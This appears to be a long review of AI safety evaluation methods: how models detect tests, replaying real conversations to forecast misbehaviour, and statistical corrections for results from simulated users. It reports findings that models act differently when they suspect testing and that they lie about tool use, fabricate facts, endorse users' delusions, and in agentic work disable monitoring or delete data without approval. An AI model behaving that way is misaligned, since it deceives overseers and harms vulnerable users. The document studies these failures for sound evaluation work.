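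Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 4.5 also leaves out the full results of tests designed to tempt the model into blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for financial crimes (quoted in Willison, 2025). Anthropic withheld them because the model had often said it was being tested. The tests were variants of only three scenarios, so Anthropic expected that the model had recognized them in other runs without saying so.

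### Experiments on behaviour

Researchers can add or remove a model's suspicion that it is being tested and leave everything else the same, which they can't do with a doctor. One method is to write a sentence into the model's reasoning, such as a remark that this looks like a test, and let the model continue from there. Another, called steering, changes the internal activity associated with recognizing a test.

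Experiments differ in how much they find a model's behaviour changes when its reasoning includes a statement that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews several of these experiments. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff inserted such statements into the reasoning of models with public weights and found little effect on their behaviour in benchmarks. Aranguri and Bloom found that stated awareness made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests on FORTRESS, a benchmark of potentially dangerous requests.

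*Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) suggests that such conflicts may arise because the effect depends on what the model thinks the test is for. The open model Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 points more often when it treated a FORTRESS request as a test of its abilities than when it treated the request as a test of safety. This comparison alone doesn't prove that the interpretation caused the compliance, because requests that look like technical puzzles might encourage both the abilities interpretation and compliance.

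The researchers therefore inserted one interpretation or the other into the model's reasoning. Ten of 11 insertions shifted compliance in the expected direction, and in the main comparison compliance differed by 21.9 points between the two interpretations. So Δ can be positive or negative. A model that treats a prompt as a safety test may look safer than it is, while one that treats it as an ability test may look more dangerous. If a benchmark produces both reactions, they can partly cancel out, so a small average effect could come from two large, opposite effects.

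In Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, suppressing the internal signs of test awareness made the model cooperate more with misuse and with harmful instructions from its operator. The suppression had only limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. *Evaluation Awareness* notes that even with this suppression, the model misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without it.

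Steering may remove only part of the model's awareness that it is being tested, in which case the real effect is larger than the measured one. It may also disturb the model in other ways, such as making it less cautious in general, and then some of the extra cooperation would be unrelated to recognizing a test. Comparing steering with equally strong but unrelated changes to the model's internal activity would help show how much of the cooperation comes from such side effects.

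So far, test awareness has most clearly affected whether a model complies with a harmful request. The evidence that it changes deception or scheming is weaker, although evaluators worry most about detection in those tests. A model inclined to scheme would have the strongest reason to behave well under observation. Experiments on models without that inclination can't show how large the effect would be in one that had it.

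A model may behave differently in tests without being aware that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes an experiment in which researchers trained models on artificial documents about how safety tests work. The models then scored as safer without stating any awareness of being tested. Real documents of this kind, including research papers about evaluation, are public and can end up in the training data of later models.

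### Where the comparison with clinicians breaks down

Doctors who suspect a covert visit usually do so because of something about the actor. A model, however, may recognize a test from its format before the simulated user has written anything odd, and better acting will not prevent this. In OpenAI's measurements, replayed conversations, whose openings came from real users, passed for real about as often as real conversations did.

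Researchers also can't reliably ask a model afterwards whether it suspected a test. A chatbot without memory between conversations has no record of the test in a new one. If researchers ask at the end of the same conversation, the question suggests a test, much as telling the doctors about the actors did in the 1999 study. The model will then produce a plausible answer from the transcript, which may not match what influenced its earlier replies. Showing the transcript to a fresh copy of the model measures only whether the test is recognizable.

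A model's written reasoning is the closest thing to a record of what it was thinking at the time, but it is incomplete, and OpenAI warns that metagaming may not stay visible in it as training continues. Doctors may also give false answers on surveys, but unlike a model's reasoning, their answers aren't used in training that could teach later doctors to leave things out.

The most practical difference is whether evaluators can discard the detected cases and still have much data left. The pharmacy researchers planned to drop any visit that a pharmacist had reported. At a detection rate of 5% or even 20%, this leaves most of the data, although the remaining clinicians may be the less observant ones. Dropping every scheming test that OpenAI's detector had recognized would leave about one run in 10,000.

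## Replaying real conversations instead of simulating users

In replay, a new model answers messages that real users sent to an older one, so the evaluator doesn't need a simulated user.

### From old conversations to a forecast

OpenAI uses replay to forecast how often a new model will misbehave in ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. **Sample.** The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model and remove identifying details. They keep each conversation up to the chosen message and delete the rest.
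2. **Reply.** The new model writes the next reply in an environment that resembles the live product.
3. **Search.** An automated audit looks through the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
4. **Grade.** A language model with fixed instructions checks each reply for each tracked behaviour. The share of replies that it marks is the forecast.
5. **Compare.** After the release, the same grader checks real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the two rates.

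The study covered about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 behaviours, including 11 kinds of unsafe content and several forms of deception. Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind. The researchers registered a first set before the model's release in March 2026 and replaced it in April with forecasts from an improved method. The model was in use by then, but they had not looked at its results.

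Because the sample is random, its mix of conversations is close to the real one, so the researchers can use the graded rate directly as a forecast. The last step shows whether the forecast was right, which few tests with stand-ins can do. But the comparison doesn't test the grader. If the grader missed half of all cases both before and after release, the forecast would look just as accurate.

### Where the forecasts succeeded and failed

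Williams and colleagues compared replay with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", a test built from real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of unsafe content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Replay correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and the challenging prompts predicted 7.

Three of the 13 cases involve extremist content. No model had failed any of the challenging prompts on extremism, so that test predicted no change, which was counted as wrong each time. This makes the test little use for forecasting extremist content, but it did not predict a change in the wrong direction. Without these cases, replay was right in 9 of 10 and the challenging prompts in 7 of 10. For changes smaller than 1.5-fold, replay had no advantage. It predicted the right direction in 8 of 14 cases, compared with 9 of 14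 for the challenging prompts.

Replay also forecasts the rates themselves. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, an error of that size would mean a forecast of about 15 or 7. Individual forecasts for GPT-5.4 ranged from almost exact to badly wrong:

| Cases per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
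|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The forecast of how often GPT-5.4 would do this was 21 times too low. A forecast that reused GPT-5.2's rate would have been off by a factor of only about three.

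Replay scored better than the assumption of no change on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score across all 20 was slightly worse. Three behaviours largely determined this result. Replay lost about as much on fabricated facts as it gained on lying about tools, and calculator hacking accounted for most of the remaining deficit.

Replay came closer to the real rate than the no-change assumption did for 8 of the 11 behaviours that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. Williams and colleagues concentrate on the large changes because these matter most for a decision about release. That is reasonable, but it favours replay, because the no-change assumption is bound to be wrong about behaviours that changed, and nobody knows before the release which ones those will be. Still, of the two methods, only replay could have shown OpenAI that lying about tools was about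 to triple.

The researchers also turned the challenging prompts into estimates of the real rates, and replay scored better on 6 of 9 kinds of content. It had scored better on 8 of 9 before they corrected a mistake that put the challenging prompts at a disadvantage. They found the mistake after seeing the results, so they don't treat this comparison as confirmation.

Replay can also reveal problems that no one thought to test for. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the automated audit of replayed conversations would have found it before the release. This is only one success, judged in hindsight, and the behaviour was fairly common.

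### Why the test environment caused the largest errors

A forecast can be wrong because the new model's users have different conversations from the old model's users, or because the test environment differs from the live product. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also replayed conversations that people had with GPT-5.4 after its release. The total error is then a product:

F / A = (F / S) × (S / A)

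F is the forecast rate, from GPT-5.4 replying in GPT-5.2's old conversations. S is the rate when GPT-5.4 replies in its own users' conversations in the test environment, and A is its actual rate in use. F and S share a model and an environment, so F / S shows the effect of using older conversations. S and A share a model and its users, so S / A shows the effect of the environment. F / A is 1 for a perfect forecast, but it can also be 1 if two errors cancel.

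With a perfect environment, the largest error for any behaviour would have been about 2.5-fold. The error for calculator hacking was 21-fold, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight.

Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was the software that generated the replies, which differed from the software behind ChatGPT. They have since fixed this. Tools are a more lasting problem, because a reply that uses a web search depends on what the search returns at that moment. Calculator hacking misuses the browser, so it may be especially sensitive to how the test environment handles it.

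OpenAI finds this result encouraging, because engineers can improve software more easily than they can predict what users will do. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were similar models released about three months apart. A model with new abilities could attract conversations unlike any in the old sample, and that difference would then cause more error.

The real rate also changes over time. For the typical behaviour, rates varied more during one model's time in use than between successive models, although OpenAI's changes to the product may explain some of this. Using only the most recent conversations might therefore improve the forecasts.

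OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) had already reported replay results and warned that the estimates sometimes had "significant biases". By July, the replay environment seemed better. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), replaying GPT-5.5's own conversations gave rates that were off by a median factor of 1.2 for unsafe content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. But a median can hide a few large errors, and large errors were the main problem with GPT-5.4.

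To predict how GPT-5.6 Sol would behave, OpenAI had it and GPT-5.5 reply in the same old conversations and compared the results, so an error that affects both models equally cancels out. From this comparison, OpenAI predicted, for example, that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. However, OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the method too much. Without that check, the accuracy of replay predictions is unknown, as it is for most other tests.

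### Replaying the work of coding agents

A coding agent can run hundreds of commands in one task, and each result depends on the state of files and outside services. Evaluators can rarely recreate all of that state. If they let an unreleased model act on live systems instead, it could cause the damage the test was meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model write the computer's responses. This form of replay needs a simulated computer but no simulated user. They tried it on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI employees. A judge saw a real continuation and a replayed one and had to pick the real one. When the simulator worked without help, the judge mistook the replay for the real continuation only 11.6% of the time. The figure rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, once the simulator could consult the original conversation, a copy of the code,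 records of past commands and read-only versions of outside services.

Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used this method on 54,218 internal coding tasks. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as disabling monitoring systems or deleting data without approval, in 34 of Astra's replies and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but with so few cases, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic from other models, so replay may conceal a test less well in agentic work than in chats.

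### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Outside researchers can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public dataset of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Contributors got free access to older ChatGPT models and agreed to the release of their anonymised chats.

Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, then compared the results with the real rates. The average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent ChatGPT conversations. Using WildChat, they correctly predicted which of two models would do better on a given behaviour 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

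In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) repeated the test with five OpenAI models and found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That is accurate enough to distinguish a failure that occurs once in 100 replies from one that occurs once in 100,000, but far too rough to show that a new model fails twice as often as the old one.

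WildChat was least accurate for six behaviours related to agentic work, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task. It contains little such work. About two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% consist only of a greeting.

Sheahan and Carroll report that errors for these six agentic behaviours were about 37 times as large as for the rest. This is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6-fold across all eight misaligned behaviours, which include these six. A ratio becomes very large when one of the rates is close to zero, so a few behaviours that hardly ever appeared in WildChat may have inflated the 37-fold figure. The agentic forecasts were also significantly worse in a separate statistical test, so they probably are less accurate, though it is unclear by how much.

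Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning either, and OpenAI's graders rely on it to recognise misaligned behaviour. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for these behaviours only slightly, from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. But it roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty, which a grader can hardly detect when the uncertainty appears only in the reasoning.

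### A near-perfect match with simulated conversations

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies. Each model replied to 10,000 prompts, and GPT-5.4 judged whether each reply contained anything misaligned. They could compare the results for 11 of the models with published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in simulated conversations designed to draw out serious misbehaviour, such as deception or undermining oversight.

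The two rankings were almost the same. Their rank correlation was 0.973, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. In 53 of 55 pairs of models, the same model ranked higher in both.

Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the similar rankings. WildChat may pick up a general tendency to behave safely that carries over to high-stakes situations. Or Petri's overall score may depend heavily on everyday faults, such as making things up or complying too readily. In that case, both tests would measure general quality, and the match would be weak evidence about rare and serious failures. They don't know which explanation is right, but comparing WildChat's ranking with Petri's scores for deception or undermining oversight alone would help to decide between them. A third possibility is that newer models tend to do better on both tests, which would make the rankings similar even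 if the tests measured different things.

The agreement between the two tests' rankings doesn't show that either test's rates are accurate. Suppose three models misbehave in 1%, 2% and 3% of WildChat conversations and in 20%, 50% and 60% of Petri's. The rank correlation would be a perfect 1, although Petri's rates are at least 20 times as high. An evaluator might therefore be able to use simulated conversations to find out which model is worse overall, but can't learn from a ranking how often users will encounter failures.

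Agreement between two tests also doesn't prove that the ranking holds in real use. When Sheahan and Carroll ranked OpenAI's models on individual behaviours, the average correlation between WildChat and real use was only 0.57. This comparison is harder than the other, because its models are more alike and single behaviours are rarer than misalignment as a whole, but it is the only one of the two that involves real use.

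The judge may also have favoured OpenAI's models, since it is one of them. Replacing it with o3 hardly changed the order, but o3 is an OpenAI model too.

### Replaying conversations that harmed people

Because dangerous conversations are rare in a random sample, *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) draws on the chat logs of 18 people who reported psychological harm, such as delusional thinking, related to their chatbot use. It uses 589 stretches of up to 20 messages selected from these logs, each containing at least one of 16 chatbot behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion, expressing romantic interest or discouraging self-harm.

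The new model replied to each user message in a stretch of the conversation, and a language model judged each reply. The researchers returned to the original transcript before each new message, so the new model's replies never affected what came later.

GPT-5.4 endorsed a delusion in 1.2% of its replies in the stretches chosen for that behaviour, compared with 36.7% for GPT-4o and 62.3% for Grok 4.20. Newer models were not always better, as GPT-4 Turbo, which is older than GPT-4o, endorsed one in 18.5% of its replies.

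When users had expressed suicidal thoughts, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of its replies, and in 41.1% when given 350 earlier messages from the same conversation. More generally, for each additional 100 messages, discouragement of harm fell by about 4 points and delusional behaviour rose by about 4 points. These estimates adjust for how often the original chatbot had already shown the behaviour. Testing with short conversations can therefore make a model look safer than it is for the people who talk to it most.

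The 11-point rise may not be due to length alone. The longer test could only include conversations with at least 350 earlier messages, while the 30.0% figure covers all conversations. People with very long conversations may have been in a worse state to begin with. The self-harm measure also depends on just 40 stretches from six people.

**Why GPT-4o scored lower when rerun.** Every model that Moore and colleagues tested showed less harmful behaviour than the original transcripts. That looks like progress, but GPT-4o had written about 64% of the original replies, and it improved too:

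| Share of replies with the behaviour | Original transcripts | GPT-4o rerun | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 62.2% | 35.5% | about 21% |
| Delusional behaviour | 86.2% | 50.3% | 15.6% |
| Claims of friendship or romance | 67.0% | 36.0% | 11.1% |
| Facilitating harm | 11.7% | 6.7% | under 1% |

The main reason for the drop is probably selection. Suppose a model endorses a delusion half the time at a certain point in a conversation. If researchers keep only the conversations in which it did so, the original rate among them is 100%, and rerunning the same model will give about 50%. Moore and colleagues expected a drop because they chose these stretches for their harmful original replies.

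The measure of discouraging violence provides a partial check. For this measure, the researchers selected stretches in which the chatbot had behaved well, so selection should make the rerun look worse. In the rerun, GPT-4o discouraged violence in 7.2% of its replies, compared with 19.1% in the original transcripts. The rates for discouraging self-harm, however, were about the same (30.0% and 28.0%). Both measures come from only a handful of people.

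The original chats may also have included context missing from the replay, such as the product's hidden instructions or memories of earlier conversations. If these made GPT-4o behave worse, replay underestimates the danger of the real product. Either way, the rerun of GPT-4o is a fairer baseline for newer models than the original transcripts. Delusional behaviour fell from 50.3% in that rerun to 15.6% with GPT-5.4.

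The percentages do not estimate how often ordinary users, or even vulnerable ones, encounter these behaviours, since the researchers selected both the people and the moments because something had gone wrong. The results are better suited to comparing models, and the main comparisons went in the same direction when Moore and colleagues left out any one of the 18 people.

### What replay leaves out

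A replayed user never reacts to the new model. In *DelusionEval*, GPT-5.4 takes over conversations in which an older chatbot may already have declared its love or endorsed a delusion. GPT-5.4 might never have let the conversation get that far, so replay could make it look worse than it is. Replay could also make a model look better than it is, because it doesn't show whether the model would give in if the user kept asking.

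This seems to have mattered little in OpenAI's forecasts. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 used conversations that people had had with GPT-5.2. Using these instead of GPT-5.4's own conversations changed no rate by more than about 2.5-fold. In early experiments, simulating further turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts either. But those results concern similar models and mostly ordinary users. In *SAFE-Teen*, how the simulated teenager reacted to a refusal could change failure rates by more than ten percentage points. For mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, OpenAI still uses simulated users that respond to the model, because some problems may emerge only in long exchanges.

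OpenAI replays conversations only from users who let the company use their data to improve its models, and it leaves out temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. People with a shameful or frightening problem may be more likely to use a temporary chat, so the sample may contain too few of the conversations that matter most for safety. Comparing the forecast with the rate after release doesn't reveal this bias, because both are based on conversations with the same kind of user.

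Protecting privacy can also alter the conversations. Moore and colleagues replaced names with invented ones, some with professional titles. These names might look odd enough for a model to identify the conversation as a possible test. OpenAI believed that removing personal details had caused some false reports of fabricated facts in the tests of GPT-5.5.

OpenAI does not expect replay to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million, but it would happen about ten times a day in a chatbot that had a hundred million conversations a day. Red teams are better suited to finding such failures.

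**Access.** Replay requires an earlier product with many users, and the company that owns the product usually controls the conversations. Researchers who collect their own conversations can share only some of them. Moore and colleagues say in one place that they provide the short histories under a data use agreement, and in another that they do not release the evaluation data. They clearly withhold the longer histories because they could not reliably anonymise them, so outsiders can't repeat the experiment with 350 extra messages.

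Companies could help outside evaluators without publishing private chats. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that companies check public datasets against their own records, as OpenAI did with WildChat. Evaluators would then at least know how large the errors tend to be, and for which behaviours the public data are too unreliable to use.

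## Correcting results obtained with stand-ins

Most evaluators have no real conversations to replay, so they test with stand-ins and correct the results afterwards. Better simulated users would make the corrections smaller, but in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026), real conversations still led the best simulator by 28.2% in naturalness.

### Reweighting

Suppose, in an invented example, that a chatbot refuses a risky request. Half the simulated users accept the refusal and half push back. The chatbot goes on to fail with 10% of those who accept and 40% of those who push back, so the test's overall failure rate is 25%. If chat logs show that only 10% of real users push back, the evaluator can replace the test's shares with the real ones:

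0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 40% = 13%

Survey researchers call this post-stratification. It corrects q, the mix of conversations, in the formula for the real rate of harm, and leaves m, the chance of failure in each type, as measured. The even split was still a good choice for the test, because with the real mix, 1,000 conversations would have included only about 100 users who push back, too few to measure that group's failure rate precisely.

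The accuracy of the corrected rate depends on how well the evaluator knows the real shares. If 5% of users push back, the rate is 11.5%, and if 20% do, it is 16%. An evaluator who is unsure should report that range.

Reweighting can't correct a failure rate that is wrong within a group. If real users who push back persist for ten messages and simulated ones stop after two, the chatbot might fail with 70% of the real ones. The true overall rate would then be 16%. In *Lost in Simulation*, simulated users seemed to make a chatbot look worse on hard tasks and better on moderate ones. Reweighting wouldn't correct those errors either, because it would only combine the wrong rates in different proportions.

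Leaving a group of users out of the test is just as serious. Suppose 80% of real users accept, 10% push back, and another 10% come back with the same request disguised as homework, and the chatbot fails with 60% of that last group. The true failure rate is then 18%, but no reweighting of the test could show it.

*Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) tests language models on benchmark prompts rewritten in the styles of different personas. Some prompts produced no usable rewrites, so the remaining ones could be easier or harder than the full set. The researchers corrected for this with post-stratification. They sorted the original prompts into ten groups by how well models had done on them, then weighted each group by its share of the original benchmark. This restores the benchmark's mix of difficulty, which may still differ from the mix in real use.

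### Measuring the error with real people

To correct m, an evaluator needs a validation sample. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, explain how to combine a small set of trusted measurements with a large set of cheap predictions. In a chatbot test, the simulated conversations play the part of the predictions. The evaluator runs many of them, and also runs a smaller number of cases twice, once with a person and once with the simulator. These paired cases show how far the simulator is off:

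corrected rate = simulated rate in the large set + (human rate − simulated rate in the paired cases)

In an invented example, the chatbot fails in 12% of 2,000 simulated conversations. The evaluator also runs 200 paired cases:

| | Fails with the simulator | Does not fail with the simulator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails with a person | 14 | 22 | 36 |
| Does not fail with a person | 8 | 156 | 164 |
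| Total | 22 | 178 | 200 |

The chatbot fails with 18% of people and 11% of simulated users in the same cases. Adding this difference of 7 percentage points to the uncorrected rate of 12% gives a corrected rate of 19%.

The standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary by chance, takes three steps:

1. Score each pair as 1 if the chatbot fails only with the person (22 cases), −1 if it fails only with the simulator (8 cases), and 0 otherwise. The average is 0.07 and the variance is 30/200 − 0.07² = 0.145.
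2. Work out the variance of the results in the large set, which is 0.12 × 0.88 = 0.106.
3. Divide each variance by its number of cases, add the two and take the square root: √(0.145/200 + 0.106/2,000) = 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points.

The 200 human cases alone give an estimate of 18%, with a standard error of √(0.18 × 0.82/200), or 2.7 points. The 2,000 simulated conversations therefore added no precision. The person and the simulator led to different outcomes in 30 of the 200 cases, so the differences between their outcomes vary almost as much as the human outcomes do.

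The uncorrected 12% estimates how often the chatbot fails with simulated users, with a standard error of 0.7 points and a 95% confidence interval of about 10.6% to 13.4%. It looks like the most precise of the three estimates, but its interval doesn't account for differences between simulated and real users.

### Giving the simulations the right weight

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, address this loss of precision by giving the simulations less weight when they predict the human results poorly. The estimate starts from the human rate and adds a fraction λ of the difference between the two simulated rates:

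corrected rate = human rate + λ × (simulated rate in the large set − simulated rate in the paired cases)

With λ = 0, the evaluator ignores the simulations, and with λ = 1, the result is the plain correction. The best value is

λ = covariance / ((1 + n/N) × variance of the simulated results)

where n is the number of paired cases and N the number of conversations in the large set. The covariance measures how strongly failures with people and failures with the simulator go together. In the example:

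1. The covariance is 14/200 − 0.18 × 0.11 = 0.0502.
2. The variance of the simulated results in the paired cases is 0.11 × 0.89 = 0.0979.
3. So λ = 0.0502 / (1.1 × 0.0979) = 0.47.
4. The corrected rate is 18 + 0.47 × (12 − 11), or about 18.5%.
5. The standard error is √((0.1476 − 0.47 × 0.0502)/200), or about 2.5 points, where 0.1476 is the variance of the human results.

Without a simulator, an evaluator would need about 238 human cases to get a standard error of 2.5 points, so the simulations reduce the standard error about as much as 38 more human cases would.

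Running more simulations would hardly help. The squared correlation between the human and simulated results is about 0.174, so even with unlimited simulations, the estimate from the 200 human cases could be no more precise than one from about 242 human cases alone (200/(1 − 0.174)). To match the precision of 400 human cases, the evaluator would need a simulator with a correlation of about 0.71 instead of 0.42.

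Published gains are of a similar size. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that added 100,000 predicted answers to 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas. The combined data were worth at most 11,275 human decisions. In two large social surveys with 100 human responses each, the gain was at most 14%.

Hullman and colleagues also ask whether a researcher with enough human data to estimate the simulator's error might do just as well with the human data alone. For a single overall failure rate, the answer will often be yes. In the example, data from the 200 people moved the estimate from 12% to about 18%, and the simulations then reduced the standard error by 0.2 percentage points. Simulations are more useful for finding failures, or for testing many variations of a conversation that the evaluator could never run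 with people.

### When the correction goes wrong

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic present their weighted estimate as always improving on the human cases alone. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this holds only for large samples. The evaluator has to estimate the weight λ from the same scarce human cases, and an error in λ can reduce precision by more than the simulations increase it. For normally distributed data with n human cases, the method helps only if the correlation between simulated and human results exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.07 for 200 cases and 0.24 for 20. These thresholds are only a rough guide here because failures are yes-or-no results.

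The confidence interval also tends to be too narrow if an evaluator uses the same cases to choose λ and to calculate the rate. This affects the 2.5 points in the example, though probably only slightly with 200 cases. As a remedy, Mani and colleagues describe splitting the paired cases in two, choosing λ on each half, applying it to the other half, and averaging the results.

An evaluator also can't use the same human data to improve the simulator and to correct it, because a simulator will look more accurate on the cases it was trained on than it is elsewhere. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) examined how best to divide 1,000 human survey responses between the two uses. Setting aside 60% to 80% for the correction gave the best balance between bias and precision. The uncorrected simulations were consistently biased, and correcting them with a small set of human responses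 brought the bias below 5%.

The most demanding requirement is that the paired cases and the large set come from the same population. If the 200 people are healthy adults who answered an advertisement, the calculation gives the chatbot's failure rate only for people like them. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026), a study of simulated experiments, tested this problem with human samples that contained too many conservatives, men or highly educated people. It points out that an unrepresentative sample causes little error if the effect is similar in every group. That assumption is risky for chatbot safety, because the groups evaluators worry about most are often the hardest to recruit.

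Evaluators who know how their sample differs from real users can combine the correction with reweighting. Hullman and colleagues describe a version that stays valid if either the weights or the model of the outcomes is right, but its validity isn't guaranteed if both are wrong.

The correction also does not remove the judge's mistakes, because the same judge scores the conversations with people. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from NAAIMES, a network of nine countries and the European Union, recommends checking automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. The plain correction formula works here too, with human ratings in place of human users.

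### Borrowing a correction from another group

An evaluator who can't test with one group of people may be able to measure the simulator's error with another group and apply the same correction. Zerhoudi (2026) tried this with opinion surveys in *Wrong Together*. Six language models answered 60 questions as people from 12 countries. For each question, Zerhoudi measured the models' average error against real survey results in seven of the countries and subtracted it from their estimates for the other five. The average error in those five fell from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points. Subtracting corrections from unrelated questions instead raised the error to 24.6 points, so the improvement depended on matching each correction to its question.

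The correction worked best where the error had been similar across the first seven countries. In the third of questions where the error was most uniform, the average error fell by 12.3 points, compared with 1.9 points in the third where it varied most. An evaluator who wants to apply a correction from healthy teenagers to depressed ones can therefore first compare the simulator's error across groups that are safe to test. If the error differs widely among these groups, there is no basis for extending the correction to depressed teenagers. If the error is stable, extending the correction is more plausible, but depression may still change how people write in a way that none of the tested groups shows.

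Subtracting one estimate from another removes any error that is the same in both, so comparisons need no correction for it. But in Zerhoudi's data the benefit was modest, with an average error of 19.9 points for the estimates themselves and 16.6 points for differences between countries.

A pilot by the US standards agency shows why a single conversion factor between methods is unlikely to work. NIST (2025) tested three AI applications with fixed prompts, with human red-teamers and with ordinary users, and scored the risk from 0 to 10:

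| Application's task | Fixed prompts | Red team | Ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning a trip | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Discussing TV without spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Planning a meal | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

Fixed prompts understated the risk found with ordinary users for two applications and more than doubled it for the third. The prompts themselves may be part of the reason, since the meal planner was given only eight, including a request for hamburgers and hot dogs "the more raw, the better". The pilot was small and each application had a different task, but a correction derived from the trip planner would have made the meal planner's result less accurate.

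### When a test finds no failures

If a chatbot never fails in the test, its estimated failure rate and the standard error are both zero, which would imply perfect certainty. The rule of three gives a more sensible upper bound on the failure rate, which is about 3/n at 95% confidence when there are no failures in n cases.

The rule follows from the chance of seeing no failures in n independent conversations, which is (1 − p)ⁿ if the true failure rate is p. The bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. For small p, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ, and e⁻³ is about 0.05, so the bound is about 3/n. For the 520 prompts in Kaur's example, the bound is 0.58%, or roughly one failure in 170. To lower the bound to one in 10,000, an evaluator would need 30,000 conversations without a failure.

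Drug researchers use the same rule when no patient in a trial has a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30, and advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects, and how many patients they followed and for how long. Both questions apply to chatbots. If a judge recognises only half of all failures, a result of no failures in n conversations supports a bound of 6/n instead of 3/n. If every conversation stops after ten messages, the result gives no bound on failures at the hundredth message.

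The rule also applies to subgroups, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. Suppose a chatbot has 2,000 conversations without a failure, and 40 of them involve a user with psychosis. The upper bound on the failure rate is 0.15% for the whole test but 7.5% for users with psychosis.

Repeated conversations with the same persona may provide less evidence than the same number of independent conversations. If 960 conversations with six personas produce no failures and are independent, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 0.31% on the failure rate. But if the chatbot always responds to a given persona in the same way, the evaluator has observed only six cases. The rule of three is too rough for so few, but the exact calculation, 1 − 0.05^(1/6), gives a bound of 39%.

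The bound applies only to the population that the test sampled. Three thousand conversations with simulated teenagers and no failures are good evidence that the chatbot fails with fewer than one in 1,000 of them, but they put no bound on its failure rate with real teenagers, who may write things that the simulator never would. To get a bound for real users from the rule alone, an evaluator has to test with real users. Two hundred such conversations without a failure would give an upper bound of 1.5% on the failure rate.

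### Designing tests that need less correction

Using more than one simulator can reveal that a result depends on the choice of model, but agreement between simulators is weak evidence that they are right. In Zerhoudi's study, the six models shared 58% of the variation in their errors. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), which studied language models as survey respondents, found that the combined answers of several models scored worse than those of each model alone.

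Disagreement between simulators is more informative than agreement, because it shows evaluators which results to prioritize for limited human checks. When Zerhoudi set aside the fifth of country comparisons on which the models disagreed most, the share of wrong results fell from 63.7% to 54.8%. Both figures exclude the many comparisons for which the data couldn't settle whether the estimate was off by more than ten points. With an error rate still above half, results needed human checks even when the simulators agreed.

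An evaluator can make up for the compliance that Zhou and colleagues found in simulators by deciding in advance how each simulated user will react to a refusal, so that some accept it, some argue, some misunderstand it and some leave. If the evaluator records the reaction in each conversation, they or a later reader with better data can reweight the results.

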